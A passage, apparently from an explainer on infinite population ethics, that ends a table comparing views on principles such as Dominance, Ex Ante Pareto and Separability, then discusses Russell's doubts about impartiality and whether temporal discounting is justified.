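| Dominance | yes | no | yes |
| Ex Ante Pareto | yes | yes | no |
| Separability | yes | yes | no |
| Avoids Pascal's Principle | yes | no | no |

Russell says he does not know whether impartiality is true, but he thinks philosophers should take the case against it more seriously. Discounting does well in this table partly because it makes infinite populations behave like finite ones, so it avoids both Pascal's Principle and the conflict over the cakes. That is an advantage, but it doesn't explain why a cake should matter less when a guest in a later cohort eats it.
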